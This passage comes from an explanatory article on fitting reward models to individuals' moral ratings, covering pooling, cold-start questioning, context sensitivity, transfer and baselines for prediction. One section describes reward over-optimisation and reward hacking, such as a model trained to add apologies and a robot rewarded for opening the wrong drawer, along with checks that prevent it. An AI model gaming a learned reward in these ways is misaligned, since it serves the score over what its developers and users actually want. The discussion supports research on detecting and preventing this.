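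The individual model's two-point advantage is too small to show that it is better, because the model's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 84 percent, which includes the pooled model's 77. The ten-point loss with images is more convincing, although those intervals also overlap slightly. Everybody judged the same dilemmas, so pooling added opinions but no new images. Pooling might have helped the image network more in a study where each person judged different dilemmas.

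People's ideas of respect varied more. Blair and colleagues identified 12 considerations that participants used, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard or picked up other people's rubbish, and only one pair of participants used the same set. The pooled model did no better than guessing, which would score 50 percent. The researchers take this result as evidence of real differences between people. Disagreement can't fully explain it, though, because participants agreed more often than chance. A good pooled model should have learned those shared opinions, so the task was probably also hard for this model.

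Neither comparison includes the intermediate approach of using reward features. The image network would learn from all nine people what is in a picture, and a few weights would then be fitted to each person. Blair and colleagues did not test this, but their results with images show why it is attractive.

### Which questions should a newcomer answer first?

A newcomer should first rate actions that divide people, such as the lie about the dead hamster, rather than actions that everyone condemns. Under partial pooling, a rating reduces the uncertainty about a newcomer's weight on a feature more when people's weights on that feature vary more. Suppose the noise variance is 400, and people's weights have a variance of 25 on one feature and 400 on another. One rating of an action with only the first feature reduces the variance for the newcomer's weight from 25 to about 24, while one rating of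 an action with only the second feature reduces it from 400 to 200.

However, the division has to reflect lasting differences between people. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of people, one choosing the first of two actions 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. A newcomer's choice then provides 0.53 bits of information about which kind she is. If everyone is instead undecided between the actions, the votes also split evenly, but her choice provides no such information. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking the same people to rate the actions again.

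Blair and colleagues' system sorted more than 1,000 recordings into groups of similar behaviour and first showed the participant the most typical recording from each group. It then asked about the recording on which its predictions were least certain. This order makes sense because a model's uncertainty doesn't reliably show which question to ask before the model has any information about the participant. But the least certain recording may also be one that the participant finds hard to judge, and Boerstler and colleagues found that answers to hard cases are less stable.

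A fixed questionnaire can't adapt to earlier answers. In recommender systems, serving someone with no history is called the cold-start problem. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use other people's complete profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together, then update their estimate of the newcomer's preferences after every answer. They argue that each person cares about only a few of the many things a system could ask about. They also found that systems trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions tended to settle on the same sequence of questions for everyone.

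### What do written descriptions add?

A developer can also fit a language model to a newcomer without training it, by putting information about the person in the prompt. This may be past ratings, as in Li and colleagues' study, or the person's own words, which can explain a rating. For example, somebody who gives a theft 60 may think that stealing food is acceptable when a child is hungry, and one sentence saying so could apply to many other actions.

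Much of the evidence comes from recommending films and products, so it applies to moral judgements only by analogy. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared written profiles with collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's preferences from those of people with similar histories. The profiles predicted new users' preferences substantially better and remained competitive as histories grew. Combining the profiles, collaborative filtering and a table of features extracted from the profiles worked best.

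*Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (2025) found that people's reviews of particular items helped language models predict their ratings more than general descriptions of their tastes did. A developer might therefore learn more by asking why someone gave the hamster lie a 10 than by asking how much honesty matters to them.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger study of chatbot users. It analysed data from 1,396 people who stated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, then rated answers from 21 language models. People who gave a quality high priority tended to prefer models that other users considered strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on the paper's text-based measures of that quality. People who asked for shorter answers gave less weight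 to length in their ratings, even in later conversations, so these requests were more informative than the stated priorities.

People differed in stable ways, but Chen and colleagues could estimate individual weights only poorly from a median of six conversations per person. Personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11.

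Blair and colleagues used conversation to learn more from each judgement. Their system asked participants to explain their judgements in one to three sentences. A language model then guessed which considerations the participants had used and suggested others, such as whether the agent took its neighbours' apples. Several participants changed or refined their idea of respect as a result. The language model used participants' answers to predict their later judgements.

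With only about four judged recordings per person, this system reached 68 percent for respect, better than the networks trained on 30 labels. A version that used only the initial explanations reached 59 percent. The full system also had an extra judgement to learn from, so the suggestions may not account for the whole difference. For the car dilemmas, the full system reached 65 percent, well below the 79 percent of the individual networks that received 26 numbers. Explanations were most useful where people understood the value differently and the important considerations were hard to list in advance.

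## Does a learned reward carry over to new actions and contexts?

An agent will soon use its reward model to score actions that nobody rated, whether the developer fits the model to a group's ratings or one person's. These actions can differ from the rated ones in four ways, and each needs its own test.

| What changes | Example | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| The action, but not its type | People rated broken promises to friends, and the robot breaks one to a plumber | A random sample of actions |
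| The circumstances | The robot breaks a promise to help an injured person | The changed version of each action, with the plain version kept in training |
| The task | People rated housework, and the robot now looks after children | Every action from one task |
| The value | People rated honesty, and the developer wants scores for loyalty | Every rating on one value |

A random split tests only the first of these. Suppose a data set describes each action in five different circumstances, and a developer puts each description into training with probability 0.8. The chance that none of the other four descriptions of a test action are in training is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. The training data therefore almost always include the same action, and probably the same circumstances too. A random split also leaves ratings for every task and every value in training. The fifty-action experiment split its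 actions at random, so its results concern new actions of the same type.

Randomly splitting the data can make the test too easy, because training and test items may share accidental cues, such as a word that appears mostly in descriptions of bad actions. Hendrycks and colleagues built a harder test for ETHICS from the examples that were hardest for two small language models. RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, classified 90.4 percent of everyday moral scenarios correctly on the ordinary test but only 63.4 percent on the harder one, where guessing would score 50 percent. Some of this drop comes from how they chose the examples, because one of the two small models was a compressed version of RoBERTa and probably made similar mistakes.

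### One broken promise, two ratings

The philosopher Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, considers a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could instead help the victims of an accident. Ross thinks he should break the promise, although the duty to keep it remains. The act tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and right because it relieves distress. Ross holds that promises normally come first, unless the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial.

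Suppose raters score the morality of breaking a promise at 20, and of breaking one to help an injured person at 85. If the reward model receives only the words "broke a promise" in both cases, and both are equally common, its best prediction is 52.5, which is 32.5 points too high for the first and too low for the second. A rating therefore applies to an action in a context, and the description given to the model has to include whatever the raters took into account.

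Short descriptions often leave out context. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a firefighter might do it to save somebody. Their labels assume ordinary circumstances, which is reasonable for testing whether a language model knows everyday morality. But a robot trained on them would not learn to break into a burning house to save somebody.

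Another part of ETHICS does supply context. In one example, the model has to decide which replies to "Could you walk my dog now?" are good excuses. It should accept that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk theirs. The best model in the 2020 study judged every reply correctly in 64 percent of the groups of replies on the ordinary test of duties, and in 37 percent on the harder one.

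### How Kaleido represents context

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Kaleido, a language model that separately predicts a value's relevance and valence in a given situation. Relevance is how likely the value is to matter there. Valence is whether the value supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. If somebody lies to protect a friend's feelings, honesty is relevant and opposes the lie, the friend's well-being is relevant and supports it, and economic well-being is irrelevant.

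To reach an overall verdict on an action a, the researchers multiply each value's relevance R by its valence V and add up the results:

V(a) = R(v₁|a) · V(v₁|a) + R(v₂|a) · V(v₂|a) + …

Here is how this might work for the promise, with invented numbers and valence on a scale from −1 (opposes) to 1 (supports).

| | Trustworthiness: relevance, valence | Compassion: relevance, valence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
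| Breaks a promise | 0.9, −0.9 | 0.1, 0 | −0.81 |
| Breaks it to help an injured person | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.9, 1 | 0.42 |

This is a weighted sum like the ones used to combine values, except that the weights come from the situation instead of the person. A user can still remove a value by setting its weight to zero.

GPT-4 generated Kaleido's training data from 31,000 situations written by people. It listed a total of 218,000 values, rights and duties, and whether each one supported the action. The researchers split the data by situation, so none of the test situations appeared in training. But two versions of the same action count as different situations, so one could be in the training set and the other in the test set.

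People judged 92 percent of the valence labels from the main version of Kaleido to be correct. But when Sorensen and colleagues asked 18 people about the relevance of each of 700 values, rights and duties, Kaleido's relevance scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with the share of people who found each one relevant. Kaleido had learned which values GPT-4 tends to list, and people may find other values important. This is a serious weakness when circumstances change, because a new circumstance often matters by making another value relevant, as the injured person does with compassion.

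The researchers also changed the circumstances directly. For "Leticia kisses Marco", consent could count for or against the action. When they added that Marco doesn't agree, consent counted against it, and when they added that he is sick, health became relevant and counted against it. They found the same behaviour in other examples but did not measure how often it occurred.

### Do judgements change when they should?

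Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how context changes the moral judgments of 22 language models. They used 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages became "your family". Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

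They also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of a dilemma. Closeness had the largest effect on people, at 12 points, and stated benefits had the smallest, at 8. But stated benefits had the largest effect on most of the models.

Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change their judgments as people did when the dilemmas were varied. GPT-4o-mini matched people's verdicts on 65 percent of the originals, while OpenHermes-2.5, another small model, matched only 35 percent. Yet OpenHermes-2.5's changes correlated better with people's for two of the three kinds of variation. With only 20 dilemmas, a measured correlation of 0.4 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, so the ranking of individual models is unreliable.

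These were not reward models trained on ratings, but a developer could test one in the same way. The developer would train it on the plain version of each action, hold out the changed version, and compare the predicted change in rating with the real one.

Emotional pictures and stories that have nothing to do with a situation should not change how it is judged, but *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding them could shift language models' judgements by 30 percent or more, even in clear-cut cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) found that 37.9 percent of dilemmas got the same verdict after superficial changes but a different one when told from another point of view. A verdict that changes with the point of view isn't necessarily a mistake, since it can matter who is telling the story.

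Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reward models for chatbots in *reWordBench*. They applied 28 changes that should not affect which of two answers is better, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. They also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table shows how often each model preferred the better answer.

| Questions | Ordinary model, original text | Ordinary model, changed text | Paraphrase-trained model, original text | Paraphrase-trained model, changed text |
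|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On the harder chat questions, the extra training cut the loss of accuracy from nearly 17 points to under 9. But it also lowered accuracy on the original text in every category, and on safety questions the ordinary model was more accurate even on the changed text.

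### Moving to a new task

Rewards should transfer to new tasks better than policies do. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless, while the reward still applies. For example, a robot that has learned the route to one kitchen will get lost in another house, but the goal of bringing the tea without spilling it stays the same.

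However, a learned reward may depend on something that only happened to accompany success. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward models on the correct rewards in simple simulated worlds. In one, a small grid, the learned reward gave significantly different values once the researchers placed goals in two opposite corners. The paper also describes a hypothetical object that destroys the goal. The learned reward would send the agent straight to this object, although reaching it would earn nothing under the correct reward.

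McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that some learned rewards fail to train a new policy from scratch. Ordinary tests can miss this because researchers usually judge a learned reward by the policy they trained alongside it. To test whether a reward model transfers to a new task, researchers should therefore freeze it, use it to train a new agent on that task, and have people judge what the agent does.

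Sometimes only part of what a model has learned transfers. Sorensen and colleagues used Kaleido without further training to sort actions from SocialChem, a collection of social norms, into three classes. Kaleido was right 48.2 percent of the time, barely better than always choosing the most common class (46.7 percent). When they refitted only the step that turns Kaleido's outputs into classes, accuracy rose to 63.0 percent. The outputs contained useful information about the new task, but the original cut-offs between classes were wrong for it.

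### From one value to another

Training a model on one value can change how it treats other values. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that making language models more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. For their study, they took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and trained four other language models on one value at a time.

They then tested each trained model on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. If training raises a model's score for a value, the effect is the share of the gap between the original score and 1 that training closes. If the score falls, the effect is the share of the original score that is lost, written as a negative number. For example, if training on honesty raises a model's score for loyalty from 0.6 to 0.8, the effect is 0.5. If the score instead falls from 0.6 to 0.3,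 the effect is −0.5.

Similarity between written descriptions hardly predicted these effects (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity in internal activity predicted them better (0.45). A developer therefore can't assume that training on one value will improve another just because their definitions sound alike. One of the activity-based methods takes the difference between a model's average activity for responses that follow a value and its average activity for responses that go against it. Two values are similar if their differences point in similar directions.

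No measure of similarity could have predicted the effects perfectly, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects can differ. For example, training on honesty may affect loyalty more than training on loyalty affects honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated that this asymmetry limits the correlation to 0.89, so it does not fully explain a correlation as low as 0.45.

The study used synthetic text and comparisons labelled by value as training data, rather than individuals' ratings, and a language model scored the tests. A low score for loyalty may also result from the trained model ranking loyalty below other values in a conflict, rather than failing to identify what loyalty requires. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about whether honesty ratings could help predict the same people's loyalty ratings.

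### How agents find overrated actions

Suppose a reward model is wrong by 5 points on average, except for one action in a thousand, which it overrates by 60. These exceptions raise its mean absolute error by less than 0.1, so they would hardly show up in a test on held-out ratings. But an agent that tries thousands of actions and repeats those with the highest scores is likely to find them. This can lead to over-optimisation, which means training an agent so strongly on a learned reward that its score keeps rising while its real performance stops improving or gets worse.

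*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this problem as a change of distribution. Developers measure a reward model's accuracy on one set of actions, but training leads the agent to different ones, which the reward model may overrate by a large margin. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to overrate answers that contained apologies. The language model trained on it kept adding apologies, which earned extra reward, until the training collapsed.

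*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured the gap between learned and true rewards while training a language model on legal reasoning. The learned reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, but the true reward stayed close to zero. Answers became 87 words longer on average, and many reached the length limit.

A robot's success rate can rise even when its reward model barely distinguishes the right action from a similar wrong one. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of a robot at work. Before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. But it scored opening the right drawer above opening the wrong one only 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. The overall figure was higher because in most failures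 the robot made little progress with any drawer, which made them easy to tell from successes.

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| The simulator's own record of success | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 31.3% | 16.0% |

The formula for the ideal trained policy explains why both outcomes became more common. Training multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and the right drawer scores 0.8, the wrong drawer 0.75 and all other failures 0.2. Starting from the shares in the first row, the right drawer rises to about 25 percent and the wrong one to about 20 percent. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace, even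 if another outcome scores higher.

The problem also appeared on a physical robot arm. Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of trials, compared with 8.3 percent before training and 10.0 percent for policies trained on the simulator's record.

### Preventing over-optimisation

Luo and colleagues used this explanation to design a check that developers can run before training. They sample the initial policy's behaviour, sort it by outcome, and see whether any bad outcome scores higher than the outcomes it competes with. The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies. In a block-stacking task, it flagged one of three block arrangements. Training then raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement, but did not increase it in the other two.

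They fixed this by scoring each attempt on new images in which every object not named in the instruction was back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. This worked as well as using the simulator's record, as the last row of the table shows. A description of a lie would be hard to correct in the same way, but the check would suit value ratings. A developer could ask people to rate a sample of the robot's actions before training, then look for types of action that people rate low and the reward model scores above average.

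The usual precaution is to penalise the policy for drifting from the original. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested this using a "gold" reward model in place of people's true preferences. At any given distance from the original policy, the penalty raised the learned reward but did not measurably improve the gold score.

The right amount of drift depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the true gain can be at most

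σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the permitted drift, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more drift can't raise this limit and makes over-optimisation more likely. More data raise it only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 37 percent.

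In experiments over the same range, which again used a large reward model in place of people, the best achievable gain closely followed the predicted curve. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The theory also assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other answer's, so it leaves out the similarities between actions that a reward model needs to generalise.

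*PIRA* (2025) describes many other remedies, such as combining several reward models or estimating how uncertain they are, as complex and hard to apply. Combining models helps most when they make different mistakes. If they all learned from ratings that favour apologies, they may all overrate apologies.

A developer can also collect ratings of the agent's new behaviour and retrain the reward model on them. In the firefighting simulation, collecting new comparisons during training turned useless policies into good ones. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

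## How well do personalised models predict individuals?

Fitting a reward model to one person is worthwhile only if the model predicts that person's ratings better than a model of the group does. To test this, researchers keep some of each person's ratings out of training, predict them, and compare the errors with those of much simpler methods.

### Simple methods that a personal model should beat

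The rater who gave the lie about the dead hamster 20 out of 100 tends to rate actions 10 points higher than other people do. The lie averaged 50 across all raters, and ratings of all actions averaged 45.

| Method | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Her own mean | 55 | 35 |
| The action's mean | 50 | 30 |
| The action's mean plus her leniency | 60 | 40 |

The third method does worst here because her objection to lying to children outweighs her leniency, but over many actions it is usually the hardest of the three to beat. A personal model that beats only her own mean may have learned just which actions everybody condemns. If it also beats the action's mean, it may have learned only that she is lenient. Beating the third method as well would show that it has learned something about her views of particular actions. When nobody else has rated the action, its mean is unknown, and the best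 substitute is the prediction of a similar model trained on everyone's ratings.

How well a personalised model seems to predict individuals can depend on the baseline it is compared with. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested a language model that imitates particular evaluators. When an evaluator disagreed with the consensus, the model chose the right label about 36 percent of the time, whereas predicting the consensus would always be wrong in these cases. Yet across all labels, the model was only about as accurate as always guessing the evaluator's most common label.

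Many researchers don't check whether their models predict individuals better than the average answer does. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 77 papers on using language models to stand in for people. Only six applied the models and compared their predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how well the average answer would have done. Ahn and colleagues made this comparison on four public data sets, mostly of survey answers. In all four, the average answer of the other participants predicted individuals better than the language models did, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

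The comparison was uneven because the language models were given a description of each person but not anyone's answers to the question. A developer with a table of ratings usually has other people's answers too. In one data set, a simple linear formula that used both the personal records and other people's answers explained 15.4 percent of the variance around the average answers, compared with 5.3 percent for the language model.

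### How good could the predictions be?

No model can predict the part of a rating that changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose a rater judges many actions twice, and the squared differences between her two ratings average 400. Half of that, 200, is the noise variance of a single rating. A model that predicted her settled views exactly would still miss her next rating by about 14 points, the square root of 200. Using her earlier rating of the same action as the prediction would give an error of about 20 points, so a very good model can be more accurate than her own previous answer.

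Ahn and colleagues estimated the limit on how well a model can predict individuals' answers, using a survey in which 2,058 people answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. After subtracting each question's average answer, they found that 61.2 percent of the remaining variance was stable. GPT-4.1-mini, given a detailed record of each person, explained less than a tenth of this stable variance. General leniency accounted for 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points, so most of what the model missed concerned people's views on particular questions.

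On an ordinary measure of accuracy, the same model scored 72.7 out of 100, lower than the average answer, which scored 75.6. The model still looked much better on this measure, because people's own earlier answers scored 81.6 and it therefore seemed to reach 89 percent of human consistency.

Researchers can also swap a model's predictions between people to check whether it tells them apart. In another data set, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 4.4 percent of the variance around the average answers when matched to the right people, and less than 0.04 percent after swapping, so the model had learned a little about individuals. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better on that data set.

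### A good average can hide a badly served minority

Even a model that beats these baselines may predict some people's ratings badly. Suppose 18 people condemn an action and two approve of it, and two models predict all 20 people's ratings.

| | Error for each of the 18 | Error for each of the two | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 60 | 7.8 |
| Model B | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

Model A has the lower average error, but an agent trained on its scores would treat the two people as if they held the opposite view. Squaring the errors before averaging would rank Model B first, with 64 against 364, but wouldn't show which people were predicted badly. Researchers should therefore calculate an error for each person and report how the errors vary, for example by giving the average for the tenth of people with the largest errors.

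In October 2026, Lowmanstone and colleagues did the per-person calculation for 15 algorithms on their 46 data sets. The algorithms ranged from simple means to neural networks with a separate output for each rater. On some data sets, predicting each text's mean rating worked better than all the other algorithms.

To measure how unusual a person's opinions were, the researchers took each text the person had rated and calculated the share of other raters who gave it a different rating. The average of these shares is the person's disagreement score. They then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

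error = a + 0.025·D + 0.001·S + c·T

Here D is the disagreement score, S is the share of texts the person did not rate, and T depends on how many of the person's ratings were in the test. All three are measured in standard deviations from the average rater in the same data set. Each pairing of an algorithm with a data set has its own constant a, so the regression compares people only with others in the same data set. The error is the mean squared error divided by the square of the scale's range.

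On a scale from 0 to 100, a coefficient of 0.025 adds 250 to the squared error. If predictions for an average rater are typically off by 20 points, predictions for somebody one standard deviation more disagreeable are off by about 25. The result barely changed when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that the algorithms favour people with popular opinions. This is plausible, but people who click at random also often disagree with others, and no algorithm could predict their ratings. Having people rate the same actions again would distinguish careless raters from those with firm minority views. The disagreement score is also crude on long scales, because it counts ratings of 80 and 81 as disagreeing as much as ratings of 80 and 0.

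### Does it help to rate more actions?

The coefficient for S did not differ significantly from zero. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.001 to 0.003, so in the example above, rating fewer texts would raise the typical error from 20 to at most about 20.7 points for each standard deviation. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who withhold ratings to protect their privacy may lose little accuracy.

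However, the regression compares different people, and people who rate a lot may differ in other ways. For example, they might get tired and rate less consistently, which would make them harder to predict and could cancel out the benefit of their extra ratings. Even then, deleting half of one such person's ratings would make the predictions worse. To test this, researchers would have to delete a random part of each person's ratings and retrain the algorithms, which Lowmanstone and colleagues acknowledge they did not do. In the PluriHarms study, which did vary the information given to a model, a person's own ratings clearly helped.

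### Personal weights tested on real people

Many tests of personalised reward models use artificial users instead of real people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, uses three common benchmarks. Two construct users who care about particular qualities of an answer, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) used two datasets of real people's choices between chatbot answers, PRISM and Community Alignment. Its model resembles the reward-features models but splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. Setting the personal parts to zero after training shows how much they contribute.

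Personalisation did not measurably improve predictions on Community Alignment. The model predicted about 67 percent of held-out choices, and removing its personal parts changed this by less than 0.1 percentage points. Personalisation did not help even for people who had made more than 200 comparisons. A person's own weights predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's weights.

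The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. In a simulated population with conflicting tastes, predictions using a person's own weights were 40 points more accurate than those using a stranger's. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. But they used features from an existing reward model without retraining them. If that model had already lost the features on which people differ, as Barreto and colleagues warn, no choice of weights could recover them. The result is evidence against adding personal weights to an ordinary reward model, and weaker evidence that people's preferences are alike.

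Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the released code for LoRe, the low-rank method. The code stored preferred answers as plain text but rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. Correcting this cut LoRe's accuracy on held-out comparisons from about 98 to 59 percent, no better than an ordinary reward model. Testing on held-out data couldn't reveal the error, because that data had the same formatting difference.

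Another test suggests that knowing the user matters mainly for style. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, took 800 pairs of answers from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant and asked models which answer the user had preferred. With no information about the user, the general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were right 55 to 65 percent of the time. Human annotators were right 83 percent of the time under the same condition, so most of the models' errors did not come from a lack of personal information.

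The researchers then added a rough profile of each user, including age group, region and education. On pairs that differed mainly in style, accuracy rose by an average of 10.7 points. On the other three kinds of pair, the average change was less than 2 points in either direction. A reward model that Hong and colleagues had trained on users' preferences improved from 76.9 to 81.9 percent overall, almost matching the annotators.

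### Personalized RewardBench

Ordinary tests of reward models often pair a good answer with a poor one, so a model can pass by recognising quality. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed *Personalized RewardBench* to compare equally good answers that differ only in how well they suit the user. They took 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, which includes each user's earlier questions and a list of about five points the user wants an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another designed to avoid them.

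Five annotators then scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers rewrote any that scored too low. The table gives the range of average scores across three subject areas.

| | Answer that suits the user | Answer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, relevance and helpfulness | 4.89–4.99 | 4.30–4.72 |
| Covers the user's points | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

General quality is similar but not equal. On questions about society and culture, the suitable answers scored 0.67 higher for helpfulness. The users did not judge the answers, so the test also depends on whether the lists correctly describe what each user wanted.

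In the main test, the reward models received the question and the two answers but no information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash did best, choosing the suitable answer 72 to 76 percent of the time depending on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67 to 74 percent and GPT-5.1 65 to 71 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent. Ma and colleagues explain that some of the users' points are things almost anyone would want. One list, for example, included communicating with a supervisor, which is sensible for most problems at work. These scores therefore measure how well the models can choose using general good sense, not how well they predict a particular person's preferences.

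Gemini 3 Flash scored 98 to 99 percent when it received the user's list. This upper limit was easy to reach because the same model had written the answers from the same lists. Giving reward models the user's earlier questions lowered their accuracy on average. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of points the user would probably want. Since each user contributes only one question, the benchmark can't show whether a model serves any individual consistently.

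Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score well on the benchmark give good results when used. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and then to train that model. The reward models' benchmark ranks correlated with their ranks in these tasks at 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. For two older personalised benchmarks, the correlations were at most 0.14. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant, and the reward model that came last on the benchmark came second in both tasks.

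### How much is it worth to know the user?

A developer may care less about prediction accuracy than about whether personalisation gives users better answers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, November 2026) estimates this from about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The paper fits a model of how much people care about accuracy, length, tables, links and other features, and how widely these tastes vary. Adding a table makes an answer slightly more likely to win with the average user, but 42 percent of users prefer the answer without one.

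The researchers then simulated users with tastes drawn from these estimates. For each prompt, they collected answers from ten language models, and a program called a router chose which one to show. The table shows how often users would prefer the router's choice to an answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user.

| What the user receives | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
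| The answer that best suits the average user | 54% |
| An answer from one model chosen for this user | 55% |
| The answer that best suits this user | 65% |
| The same, with tastes learned from 40 choices | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer, with the user's tastes stated in the prompt | 68% |
| The best of the original and steered answers from six models | 77% |

The last two rows come from a smaller set of 100 prompts, on which the router with information about the user also scored 65 percent. Stating the user's tastes in the prompt therefore did about as well as choosing among ten models. Links accounted for 42 percent of the gain from stating tastes, and the researchers' model scores responses higher for including links, even broken ones. Without that credit for links, stating tastes would win 61 percent of the time and the router 64 percent.

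All these figures are predictions, and Fradkin and colleagues collected no new human votes. Their estimates also treat every vote as if it came from a different person, so someone who wants a table today and plain text tomorrow looks the same as two people with opposite, lasting tastes. If much of the variation comes from individuals wanting different things at different times, learning from a user's past choices will help less than predicted. This could be one reason why Eldagla and colleagues, who followed the same people across many choices, found no benefit from personal weights.

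### Is a separate reward model necessary?

Fradkin and colleagues' results give little reason to train a separate reward model for each user. Their simulated users share one model and differ only in 17 numbers, and turning a few of those numbers into plain instructions is enough to steer a chatbot. However, the instructions in the table came from the simulated users' exact tastes, which a developer would not know and would have to learn. Instructions based on tastes learned from 40 choices kept 63 percent of the gain. Asking people directly may work less well, since Chen and colleagues found that people's stated priorities predicted their ratings poorly. Knowing that someone likes tables also doesn't help predict how they would weigh honesty against compassion.

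Evidence from real users' conversations is less favourable to personalised prompts. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), language models extracted facts about 50 users from their past conversations and used the relevant ones in new answers. Annotators judged the personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6 percent of cases, although language models acting as judges rated them much more highly. The annotators were not the users, who might have noticed improvements that a stranger would miss. But some of the extracted facts were unreliable. For example, a model concluded from a single translation request that the user was learning French.

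## When should one person's ratings outweigh the group's?

Suppose the owner of a household robot likes blunt answers and also sees nothing wrong with lying to the neighbours. A personalised reward model could learn both equally well, but they affect different people. The owner is the one who hears the blunt answers, but if the robot breaks the neighbours' fence and tells them the wind did it, they pay for the repair, even though her reward model was trained on none of their ratings.

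So even if the robot knows the owner's values accurately, that doesn't settle whether it should act on them. More ratings from her would make the robot more certain that she approves of the lie, but the lie would still deceive the neighbours. Here are some invented morality ratings for what the robot might tell them.

| | Owner | Neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the damage bluntly | 60 | 80 |
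| Admits the damage gently | 40 | 85 |
| Blames the wind | 90 | 5 |

The owner rates the lie highest, while the neighbours rate the gentle admission highest. A developer could instead discard anything the neighbours rate below 20 and pick whichever remaining option the owner rates highest. The robot would then admit the damage bluntly, so the owner's ratings would determine its tone but not whether it lies.

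Many actions are harder to sort. Advice to a user about a quarrel with her sister reaches only the user, but it may change how she treats her sister. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that content suited to each person's views can create echo chambers and divide public debate, even though each answer has only one reader.

### Who should set the limits?

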